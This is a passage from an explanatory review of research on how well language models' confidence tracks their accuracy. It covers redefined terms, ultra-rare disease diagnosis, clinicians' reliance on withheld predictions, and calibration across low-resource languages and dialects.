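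To test whether familiarity itself causes the errors, the researchers made up a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some words were common but had a new meaning, some were invented, and some kept their usual meaning. The models saw examples of each word in use but not its definition, then answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows how often two models were wrong, and how well two signals from DeepSeek V4 Flash separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

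| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra: wrong | DeepSeek V4 Flash: wrong | AUROC of agreement among ten answers | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Common words with new meanings caused far more errors than invented words, which can't have appeared in the models' training, so rarity was not the main problem. A model has to work out an invented word's meaning from the passage, but it can read a familiar word in its usual sense and often still produce a sensible answer.

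The confidence signals also did worst on redefined words. Stated confidence was moderately useful for invented words, but for redefined ones it was no better than chance (0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.55). Agreement among repeated answers was hardly better. An unfamiliar word can thus give a model a reason for caution, while a familiar one can hide the fact that anything is missing. Unfamiliar words don't always lead to caution, however, as the confident definitions of invented terms in PHANTOMBENCH showed. The errors on redefined words resemble the errors of association described earlier, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, which were also hard to tell apart from right answers.

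Asking the same question again often didn't expose errors about redefined words. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 168 of these questions wrong on its first attempt. When the researchers asked each one ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 74 of them, and most of its answers were still wrong on 110. This seems to conflict with the three-city study, in which agreement did indicate accuracy, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. When a model has to cite and summarise a subsection it never learned well, its guesses will vary, as GPT-3.5's page numbers did, whereas a model that reads "Trademarks" in the usual sense will keep giving the same wrong answer.

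Checking with a second chatbot may not help either. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made on the same questions, compared with about 29% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Some of these questions may have been harder for any reader, but a user who takes agreement between two chatbots as confirmation would often be misled for the same reason as before.

Models can usually apply a local definition when they have one. On the made-up vocabulary, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. In a separate test of 1,244 human-written questions, GPT-6 Astra followed a stated new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95%, but the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time.

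The researchers also had the model write its own definition first, from what it already knew about the field. Accuracy then reached only 71%, because the model's definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. A student who asks whether an appeal is in time might run into the same limit. Suppose the student copies in the rule, which allows ten working days, but not the page on which the university excludes its closure periods from "working days". If the model reflects on what "working day" means, it will only return to the usual definition, so it needs the missing page.

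On questions about contracts, the confidence of another model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the researchers added a short explanation of the term. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.87. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures don't describe the same set of errors. Still, they suggest that confidence can reflect how well a model has handled the information it was given without reflecting what that information leaves out.

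Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Adding the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84% on 1,500 questions, many of which the researchers had chosen because they expected them to be difficult. The definition corrected 163 errors, left 157 in place and turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions depend on other parts of the document, and in one case the answer was in an exhibit that had been redacted from the published contract. On another 671 questions, which the researchers wrote around the definitions, adding the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. Adding a definition therefore works reliably when it contains the whole answer, but less well when the model must combine it with other clauses.

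Faulty answer keys may account for some of the remaining errors, because models drafted most of the questions and their keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each collection. Both supported the key for 18 of the questions about the made-up vocabulary, but for only 13 of those about contracts. One author then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the checking models had disagreed about, and found 14 of them invalid or without enough support in the source. Faulty keys matter especially for the finding about repeated errors, because a model that consistently gives the right answer will appear to repeat an error if the key is wrong. The results for the made-up vocabulary are less exposed to this problem, and they also show the difference between familiar and invented words most clearly.

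The questions had no option to abstain or ask for the definition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would have asked the student for the missing page. How often the problem arises in practice is also unknown. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to two existing public tests of contract reading, the scores changed by at most 0.3 points on one and 1.1 on the other. The smaller change was on a test of what a clause says. Tenants and students more often need to know whether a clause covers their own case, which can depend on the definition of a single word.

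## Does a model's confidence fall when the patient has a rare disease?

Epidemiologists estimate how many people have each disease, whereas nobody knows how many tenancies resemble Klaus Elmfelt's. Researchers can therefore sort patients by how rare their disease is and check whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 patients sampled from a collection of 10,374 records. Each record lists a patient's findings in standard terms, such as "seizures" or "short stature", and gives the confirmed diagnosis. The models received only the findings, then named and ranked up to five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The researchers called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people in a million and less rare if it affects more. They analysed diseases of undocumented prevalence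 separately.

### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

The table shows how often some of the systems put the right disease first, as a percentage of patients.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6 | 4.3 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical model) | 46.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| Symptom-matching program | 31.4 | 25.6 |

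Llama 3.1 8B did best on ultra-rare diseases among the study's eight small open models, the kind a hospital can run on its own computers. DeepSeek's 22.4% is slightly too high, because it returned a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, and the other 90 were harder cases.

The symptom-matching program, which is not a language model, compares a patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives distinctive findings more weight. Its accuracy is uncertain because 98.7% of the patient records came from one curator's account, and the same curator wrote many entries in the disease profiles. The 25.6% figure already excludes profile findings that came only from the patient's own case report. A stricter control, which probably removes too much, reduces it to 5.2%. On 243 patients with ultra-rare diseases from three independent collections, the program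 scored 23% overall, but its scores on the individual collections ranged from 0% to 54%. It may therefore be no better than DeepSeek, although it probably beats most of the small models.

Jiang and colleagues don't report average confidence for each group of patients, but it can be roughly estimated from Qwen 32B's expected calibration error, which was 42 percentage points for less rare diseases and 73 for ultra-rare ones. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus this error, or about 83% and 77% respectively. So its confidence fell by around 6 points while its accuracy fell by 36. The estimate is rough partly because the calibration analysis used a looser rule for matching disease names.

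Even so, the confidence scores contained some information. For patients with ultra-rare diseases, Qwen 32B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.905, though the model gave only about 39 right answers. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was near chance, at 0.509. The probabilities Qwen assigned to its own words were misleading for these patients (AUROC 0.36), so a system that abstained when they were low would have tended to discard right answers and keep wrong ones. This may be because the names of common diseases are easier to predict than those of rare ones, whatever the patient has.

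Confidence scores weren't usable even when they ranked answers well. Many of Qwen's answers had the same score, so a threshold meant to select the 10% of ultra-rare patients with the most confident answers selected 16%. Qwen was right about only 16% of those selected, though this was nearly four times its average accuracy. For Llama, the same threshold selected 92% of patients.

This kind of overconfidence may have little to do with rarity itself. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If confidence generally changes less than difficulty does, a model will be very overconfident about a very hard group of patients even when it has detected nothing unusual about them.

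Greater medical knowledge also does not guarantee better calibration. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration. Calibration also varied between medical specialties.

### A limit that no confidence score can beat

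Suppose Llama 3.1 8B is given 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases and ranks the right disease first for 46 of them. If a doctor relied on the model only for the 100 patients about whom it was most confident, 54 of those diagnoses would be wrong even if all 46 right ones were among them.

In general, let p be the fraction of all cases that a system gets right and c its answered share. Out of N cases, it has pN right answers and gives cN answers. The number of right answers it gives can't exceed either figure, so dividing the smaller by cN gives

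accuracy on answered cases ≤ min(1, p/c).

With p = 4.6% and c = 10%, the limit is 46%. For the eight small models it ranged from 7% to 46%, so none of them could correctly diagnose half of the tenth of ultra-rare patients it was most confident about. Better calibration wouldn't help, because confidence is only used to choose among answers the model has already produced. Reaching 50% would require a more accurate model, a smaller share of patients answered, or a less demanding definition of success. For example, if an answer counts as correct when the right disease appears anywhere in the list of five, 50% becomes mathematically possible for four of the eight models.

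This limit restricts how useful a model's answers can be, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising that a case is beyond its ability. A model that stated 5% confidence for every patient with an ultra-rare disease would be well calibrated for the group, and its low confidence would be a good warning, even though it couldn't pick out a tenth of the cases in which its answers were reliable. Similarly, a chatbot that gets 5% of questions about a small country's tenancy law right should decline nearly all of them.

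A model's accuracy can be far below the formula's limit. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama was correct for only about 11% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases about whom it was most confident (2% to 3% of that group), although the limit for them was 100%.

DeepSeek did much better. In its three set-ups, two of them without reasoning, it was right for 69% to 79% of the tenth of patients it was most confident about. Those percentages come from ranking right answers first whenever patients tied on confidence. With ties broken at random, only one set-up reached 50%.

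The records also give models an advantage they wouldn't have at a first appointment, because experts compiled the findings after the diagnosis. To imitate a less complete record, the researchers removed 30% of each patient's findings, starting with the most distinctive. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy without reasoning then fell from 18.6% to 5.6%, and only 21.5% of the diagnoses in its most confident tenth were correct. Relying on the model's confidence would therefore be much less safe for a patient whose doctor hasn't yet noticed the most distinctive symptom.

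### Is the right answer among the candidates?

A diagnostic system can be uncertain about whether its first answer is right, or about whether the right answer is among its candidates. Jiang and colleagues show that detecting these two kinds of uncertainty requires different signals.

A program might score each disease on its list by how well it fits a patient. One patient's two best scores might be 80 and 60, and another's 30 and 10. The leading disease is 20 points ahead in both cases, but nothing on the list fits the second patient closely, which might mean that the true disease is missing from it.

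The algebra is short. If each disease's score is s = b + r, where b is a level shared by all the candidates for that patient and r is specific to the disease, then the gap between the two best is

s₁ − s₂ = (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂.

Using the gap cancels b, the level the scores share. This helps in judging the first answer, because b can be high for irrelevant reasons. In the symptom-matching program, a patient with many recorded findings tends to get a higher top score whatever the diagnosis. Among the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the highest top scores, the program was correct for 46%. Among the tenth with the largest gaps, it was correct for 81%, but for only 12% under the strict control for shared curation. If b is low because no candidate fits, however, using the gap discards the evidence that the right one is missing.

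The researchers couldn't test this second use on patients because the right disease was always on the list, so they tested it on a system that searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for ones relevant to a claim. Hiding a random quarter of the abstracts left about 24% of the 300 claims with no relevant abstract. The gap was better than the top score at predicting whether the first result was relevant (AUROC 0.83 against 0.75), but worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained (0.68 against 0.72). The pattern was similar when they hid entries from a medical dictionary, although the raw top score was a good guide only for a system whose scores were comparable across cases.

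An unfamiliar case is more like one where the correct diagnosis is missing from the model's candidates. A model that has never learned about a disease can't propose it, so all its candidates are wrong, but one may still fit much better than the others. Confidence based on comparing the candidates then gives no warning that the correct one is missing. Similarly, a Californian rule could fit a Danish tenant's question much better than the other rules the model considers.

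Language models don't normally score a fixed list, so the algebra doesn't transfer directly. But *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found a comparable division in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary confidence in an answer indicated whether it was right, but not whether the question had an answer. A probe on the hidden state recovered much of the missing information. On naturally occurring questions that contained a false assumption, methods trained on the model's output performed at or near chance.

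In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5's average confidence fell more, from 81% on the original questions to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%. As a result, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

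The wording of the replacement option probably makes the models look worse than they are. The questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, but it wasn't on the list, so a model that could work out the answer had no accurate option to choose. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The questions also came from general exams rather than from patients with rare diseases. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), which also tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, found that an explicit option to abstain did far more to produce safe abstention than a larger model or more advanced prompting.

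Asking a model whether a patient is unusual may be easier than inferring it from the model's confidence in a diagnosis. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models the information available at a first visit, such as medical history and physical examination results, and asked how likely the patient was to have a rare disease. On 31,505 test cases, GPT-5's estimates separated patients with rare diseases from the others with an AUROC of 0.905. A model that the researchers trained for the task reached 0.917. In a separate test with 23 physicians, unaided doctors missed almost two thirds of the rare cases.

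If these results hold in practice, a model can recognise that a patient is unusual without becoming less confident in its diagnosis. PHANTOMBENCH found a similar contrast between asking models whether an invented term existed and asking them what it meant. However, the medical result may be flawed. The researchers searched for rare diseases in published case reports and added hospital records from other sources. Doctors publish a case partly because it is remarkable, so a model might tell the two kinds of document apart by their style or choice of detail. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the published reports in training.

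The same concern applies to GPT-5's diagnoses in that study. GPT-5 ranked the correct disease first for 57% of rare-disease patients at the first visit and 81% once test results were available. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's 22%, because GPT-5 received fuller case descriptions and was tested on rare diseases in general, not only ultra-rare ones.

### Rare among patients or rare in text?

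A disease can affect very few people and still have a large literature, so prevalence is an imperfect measure of how well the training data covers it. This is why the studies of trivia questions counted documents instead.

The fame of some diseases clearly affects Jiang and colleagues' results. Their full collection has 1,167 patients with less rare diseases, but more than a third of them have neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder. When the researchers gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. Accuracy on these diseases had been roughly 9 to 25 times as high as on ultra-rare diseases, but with equal weighting it was only 2 to 6 times as high. A few well-known diseases therefore account for much of the apparent drop in accuracy between the two groups, but not for the models' failure on ultra-rare diseases,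 where accuracy remained below 5%.

The researchers then tried to separate a disease's rarity among patients from its rarity in the models' training text. They couldn't count mentions in that text, so they used the number of patients with each disease in their collection as a stand-in for how much doctors had published about it. When they compared diseases with similar numbers of patients, 95% of the accuracy gap remained. When they paired each less rare disease with its nearest ultra-rare match, the gap was slightly larger than the original. But this second check used only 13 pairs, and the number of records in one collection is a poor measure of how much a model's training text contains about a disease. Jiang and colleagues accept that the checks can't rule out differences in training text as the explanation.

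They also argue that the models fail to use the evidence they are given, because the symptom-matching program can identify the right disease from the same findings. The program's success doesn't seem to rule out thin coverage of the disease in the models' training text. The program has a profile of every disease to compare with the patient, whereas a language model must have learned the profile from that text. If the text contained little about the disease, the model has the patient's findings but little to compare them with.

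Other studies found that prevalence had less effect. Jiang and colleagues cite RareArena, a collection of published case reports on which accuracy didn't fall as diseases became rarer but did vary with how often medical articles mentioned them. This fits an explanation based on coverage. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models that interpret medical images as well as text, found that they performed about as well on cases that experts had labelled rarer as on more common ones. The rarer cases may include many diseases that textbooks describe at length, so this result doesn't contradict the collapse on ultra-rare diseases.

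### When a familiar case lacks information

Even when a patient's illness is common, the record may be incomplete or contradictory. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether warning a model about this would lower its confidence. They added notes to the 500 exam questions, and the strongest note said that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 80%, and its accuracy barely changed. The researchers interpret the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But they hadn't removed any information, so the questions were as easy to answer as before, and a well-calibrated model should have kept roughly the same confidence.

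For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote a program that generated 45 short case descriptions in which the model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Some cases omitted useful details, such as a relative's account, and others included signs of both conditions. Each case was tested with three versions of the prompt, giving 135 trials. The confidence of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, fell by about 5 points when details were missing but by only 0.1 points when the evidence conflicted.

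On the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model seemed underconfident overall, with 78% average confidence and 93.5% accuracy. But when moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression, it was right only 44% of the time, at 73% confidence. A good average can hide this kind of local failure, as in the earlier example of the 100 tenants. This result rests on very little evidence, though, because the model got four of only nine trials right, and those nine came from three case descriptions, each worded three ways.

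Nazzal also ran the test on newer models. GPT-5's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.919). GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so the test can't show whether its confidence would have been lower on a wrong answer. None of these clinical studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The best current models may diagnose ultra-rare diseases considerably better than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but it is not known whether they are less confident when they are wrong.

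### What warnings cost

A clinic might want a guarantee that, for example, no more than 20% of the diagnoses it treats as confident are wrong. A method called conformal calibration can provide this guarantee by using patients with confirmed diagnoses to set the confidence threshold. It assumes that future patients will resemble them. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy for the most confident tenth of diagnoses would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases.

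More patients wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the guarantee can be least reliable for unfamiliar diseases, where a warning is needed. When the test included only diseases absent from the calibration data, errors exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of trials, compared with 13% to 23% when the same diseases could appear in both sets.

A confidence signal can also exclude patients whom the system could help. Jiang and colleagues propose using the symptom-matching program to list possible diseases for every patient and flag the cases in which the top one stands out. It flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but about 25% of those with more than 15. Yet the program was correct for about 19% of the first group, not much below the 24% for patients with eight to eleven findings. The gap between the scores of the top two diseases grows with the number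 of findings, so patients at a first appointment, or in hospitals that keep less detailed records, can't qualify. Correcting for this would reduce accuracy among flagged patients with ultra-rare diseases from 81% to about 71%.

Doctors may also react when no prediction is shown. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the system would hide a prediction.

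| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did when the AI misled them. Jiang and colleagues cite this as proof that people read an absent prediction as evidence that the disease is absent, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation only as a possibility. After the three cases without AI, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a withheld prediction didn't mean a negative one before they could continue. They may instead have given more weight to the causes whose predictions they could still see. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed.

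Experience with such tools may reduce the effect. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had, although the two groups also differed in age and training. The experiment used a specialised prediction tool, not a chatbot, and involved common illnesses. If doctors respond similarly to a missing confidence flag, they might discount a rare disease that is correctly listed first, most often when the patient has too few recorded findings to receive a flag.

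## Does confidence stay reliable across dialects and languages with little text?

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Danish gives it a clue about which country's law applies. But the model has probably trained on far less Danish than English, so it may make more mistakes in Danish. These mistakes would do less harm if the model's confidence fell by as much as its accuracy, because the user, or the software around the model, could treat its answers with more caution.

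Earlier research suggests that models' confidence is often less reliable in languages with little text. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises studies from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration in these languages and in languages unlike English. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model was more than 99% confident on 55% of the Arabic questions and got only 52% of those right. In English, it was that confident on 69% of questions and got 66% of those right. The two sets contain different questions, so the Arabic ones may have been harder. Comparisons between languages are fairer when the same questions are translated into each one.

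### Why an English threshold fails in Tamil

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, used translated questions to test 25 decision models in English and 13 other languages. A decision model receives a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. A company might use one to send complaints to the right department or to block harmful messages. With selective prediction, the company's software accepts the most probable option only if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or another model.

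The 25 models are adapted from open language models such as Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Du and colleagues work at universities in Singapore and Vietnam, so they appear to be independent of the models' makers.

All 25 models were less accurate in each of the 13 other languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The table gives the changes from English for some of the languages, averaged over the models.

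| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

For the last column, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of each model's accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. Out of 100 English questions, the models accepted about 85 answers, and about four of those were wrong. Out of 100 in Tamil, they accepted about 80, and eight were wrong. The models got some questions wrong in Tamil that they had got right in English, and their confidence often didn't drop enough for those answers to fall below the threshold.

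A separate, higher threshold for Tamil can bring accuracy back to 95%, but 40% of Tamil requests would then go to a person or another model, compared with 15% in English. The share is so large partly because confidence also ranks answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.895 in English. Finding the new threshold requires labelled Tamil examples, although about 200 were nearly enough.

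Temperature scaling is a less demanding correction. It divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing its answers. With 500 labelled examples per language, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in Du and colleagues' tests from 4.1% to 2.9%. In the Arabic medical test, it cut Qwen's ECE from 49% to 3.5%, but Qwen still answered only 43% of the questions correctly.

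The lag in confidence also depended on the task. It was close to zero for reasoning problems. On knowledge questions, which are the closest to what a chatbot user might ask, accuracy in Tamil fell by about 20 points, and confidence fell by about 8 points less. The loss of accuracy also depended on the original language model. All eight decision models based on Qwen3.8 lost between 13 and 18 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2 and 6. Someone using a service built on one of these decision models would rarely know which language model it was based on.

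The averages probably understate the problem for real users, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions and its translations were easier than human ones. On one reading test, accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English with human translations and 6.2 points below with the model's. People who write in Tamil about their own problems aren't translating from English, so their wording may be even harder for these models.

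### When average confidence keeps up

One model's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy in Indonesia's regional languages. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) had Jev, TypeSafe AI's commercial decision model, label the sentiment or emotion of sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Makassarese. The researchers work at a university in Jakarta, funded the study themselves and declare no competing interests.

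Jev was less accurate in languages that share few words with Indonesian. Giving it the original Indonesian sentence instead of the Buginese version raised its accuracy by 37 points. Its calibration was no worse in the regional languages, although Fadli and colleagues had predicted before seeing the results that it would be. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.6 points lower than in Indonesian on one set of sentiment questions and 2.0 points lower on another, with no significant difference on emotion questions.

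They also conclude that Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the regional languages, but this is less certain. Their measure sorts answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top one, two, three and so on, and averages these rates. A worse ranking increases the result, but so do more mistakes. If the confidence scores were random, the measure would on average equal the model's overall error rate. Jev made more mistakes in the regional languages, so the increase of 4 to 9 points doesn't prove that its ranking got worse. It does mean that if users accepted the same share of answers, most confident first, more of them would tend to be wrong. Du and colleagues' result for Tamil is better evidence of a weaker ranking, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

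The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Fadli and colleagues compared regional languages with Indonesian rather than English, and Jev may already have been poorly calibrated in Indonesian because, according to TypeSafe AI's documentation, it is primarily tuned on English. Fadli and colleagues also tested only sentiment and emotion, and they cite an audit that found three times as much calibration error in Russian as in English. Their result doesn't apply to every model either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as accurate as Jev on the same sentences, but its ECE was between 4 and 13 points higher.

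Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, argues that miscalibration depends on the task rather than the language. Imam founded Bineric AI, which makes the Zuse decision models, so this is a company's account of its own product. When Zuse answered the same reading and topic questions in 26 European languages, the gap between its confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across languages, barely more than the 1.4 expected by chance. Across question sources, the gap ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence.

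Imam's test had only 400 questions per language, though, so it could easily miss a small effect. In Du and colleagues' results, confidence lagged behind accuracy by only about one point in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and accuracy hardly fell on topic questions. Zuse's calibration in Europe is also weak evidence about languages outside its training. Across 210 languages, Zuse scored 23 to 28 points lower in those missing from the original model's documented list.

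### Do these results apply to chatbots?

Developers adapt decision models and chatbots from the same kinds of language model. Before any training on decisions, Qwen3.8 was 21 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, so a chatbot based on it would probably have a similar weakness.

The confidence results transfer less easily to chatbots. A decision model has to choose from a list, whereas a chatbot can hedge, ask a question or decline, and its user normally sees words rather than a probability. Later training can also change how confidence varies with language. In untuned Gemma 4, confidence was 0.2 points higher outside English even though accuracy was 2.8 points lower. In the published decision models based on it, confidence was lower outside English, but it fell by less than accuracy.

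Some chatbots' stated confidence is more reliable than the confidence Jev calculates. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on English texts. Jev's median expected calibration error was 15.7%, lower than the error for the stated confidence of 16 of the models. The other three, all Claude models, had errors of 6.6% to 7.5%. A chatbot may therefore do better or worse than a decision model's result suggests.

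*Beyond the Final Layer* provides more direct evidence. It tested Llama 3 on questions the model had to answer in its own words. For trivia, the ECE of its stated confidence was 27% in English and averaged 41% in other languages. For mathematics, the figures were 13% and 24%. This small model dates from 2024, and newer chatbots may do better, but the results show that the difference between languages isn't limited to decision models.

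Poorly calibrated models can be underconfident as well as overconfident outside English. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3 was underconfident overall but overconfident in some languages. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, was overconfident in every language tested, including English.

Calibration error (ECE) can also be low when a model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language with little text online, Llama 3's ECE was 8%, the lowest after English. But it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Across the 15 languages tested, ECE was similar in languages with a lot of text (22%) and those with little (23%). AUROC varied more with the amount of text, from 0.80 in English to 0.67 in the languages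 with a lot of text and 0.61 in those with little.

### Are earlier layers better calibrated?

A model's confidence normally comes from the probabilities it calculates after its last layer. *Beyond the Final Layer* applied the same calculation to the hidden states of earlier layers. The paper still took the model's answer from the last layer, and recorded how probable each earlier layer made that answer.

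In English, calibration improved through the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in somewhat earlier layers, starting around layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The researchers suggest that the late-middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that training focused on English distorts the last layers. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the training.

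Confidence from earlier layers was much better calibrated on new exam questions. Llama 3's average ECE fell from 22% to 14% with the single best layer, and to 6% when the researchers averaged several layers chosen separately for each language. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.64 to 0.73. Choosing layers for each language reduced Aya's ECE from 24% to 11%, but its AUROC stayed at 0.68. Aya had been overconfident everywhere, and the method seems mainly to have lowered its confidence overall without making wrong answers easier to find.

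On mathematics problems that Llama 3 had to work out in writing, choosing layers by language cut the average ECE outside English from 38% to 19%, but raised it in English from 15% to 18%. The method requires labelled examples in each language and access to the model's hidden states, so only a developer could use it to improve a warning.

### Dialects

Evidence about dialects is much scarcer. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on Indian English because its training probably contained little of it. But its expected calibration error was 6.3%, compared with a median of 15.7% on seven other tasks with short texts. It was the best calibrated of 22 models on the Indian English task, and when it was at least 90% confident, it was right 92% of the time.

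The task was to identify which grammatical feature of Indian English appeared in each of 266 short texts. This is a linguist's exercise, so good calibration on it doesn't show how Jev would perform if an Indian English speaker described a medical or legal problem. Jev's calibration also varied greatly between tasks. When it judged the empathy in messages of support, it was at least 90% confident in 78% of its answers, but only 38% of those confident answers were right.

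Research on African American English has measured models' accuracy, but not whether they are less confident when they are less accurate. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite exam questions in the dialect, then gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 71% on social science and from 80% to 69% on the humanities. Its explanations also used simpler language when the question was in African American English.

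Native speakers rated the realism of the rewritten sentences 8 out of 10 on average. But when the researchers converted the questions back to standard English, about 6% no longer had the same meaning, so the rewriting itself may have caused some of the errors. Few people would write an exam question in dialect anyway. A better test would use real questions from dialect speakers.

No published study seems to have compared a chatbot's confidence with its accuracy for speakers of African American English or Nigerian English. The Arabic medical study gives results for Arabic as a whole, so it can't show whether calibration differs between, say, Egyptian and Moroccan speakers. Nobody knows whether GPT-4's confidence also fell by 14 points on the social science questions, a drop that might have given users some warning.

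### How users interpret certainty in different languages

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people who misinterpret its expressions of confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both the models' calibration and people's interpretation of their wording. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages and asked them to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. People who knew the language well, or classifiers trained on their ratings, sorted the expressions into weak, moderate and strong.

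The researchers also recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both their languages, with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The table shows how often emphatic answers, those expressing strong certainty, were wrong, and how often participants relied on them.

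| Language | GPT-4o: emphatic answers wrong | Llama 3.1 70B: emphatic answers wrong | Participants relied on emphatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| French | 16% | 43% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 66% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 53% | 79% |

In Mandarin, which the experiment with users did not include, 18% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong. Its emphasis was still some guide to accuracy. In German, for example, 15% of its emphatic answers were wrong, compared with about 22% of all its answers. Llama 3.1 70B got about 66% of questions in German wrong whether or not it was emphatic, so its emphasis there was almost no guide to accuracy.

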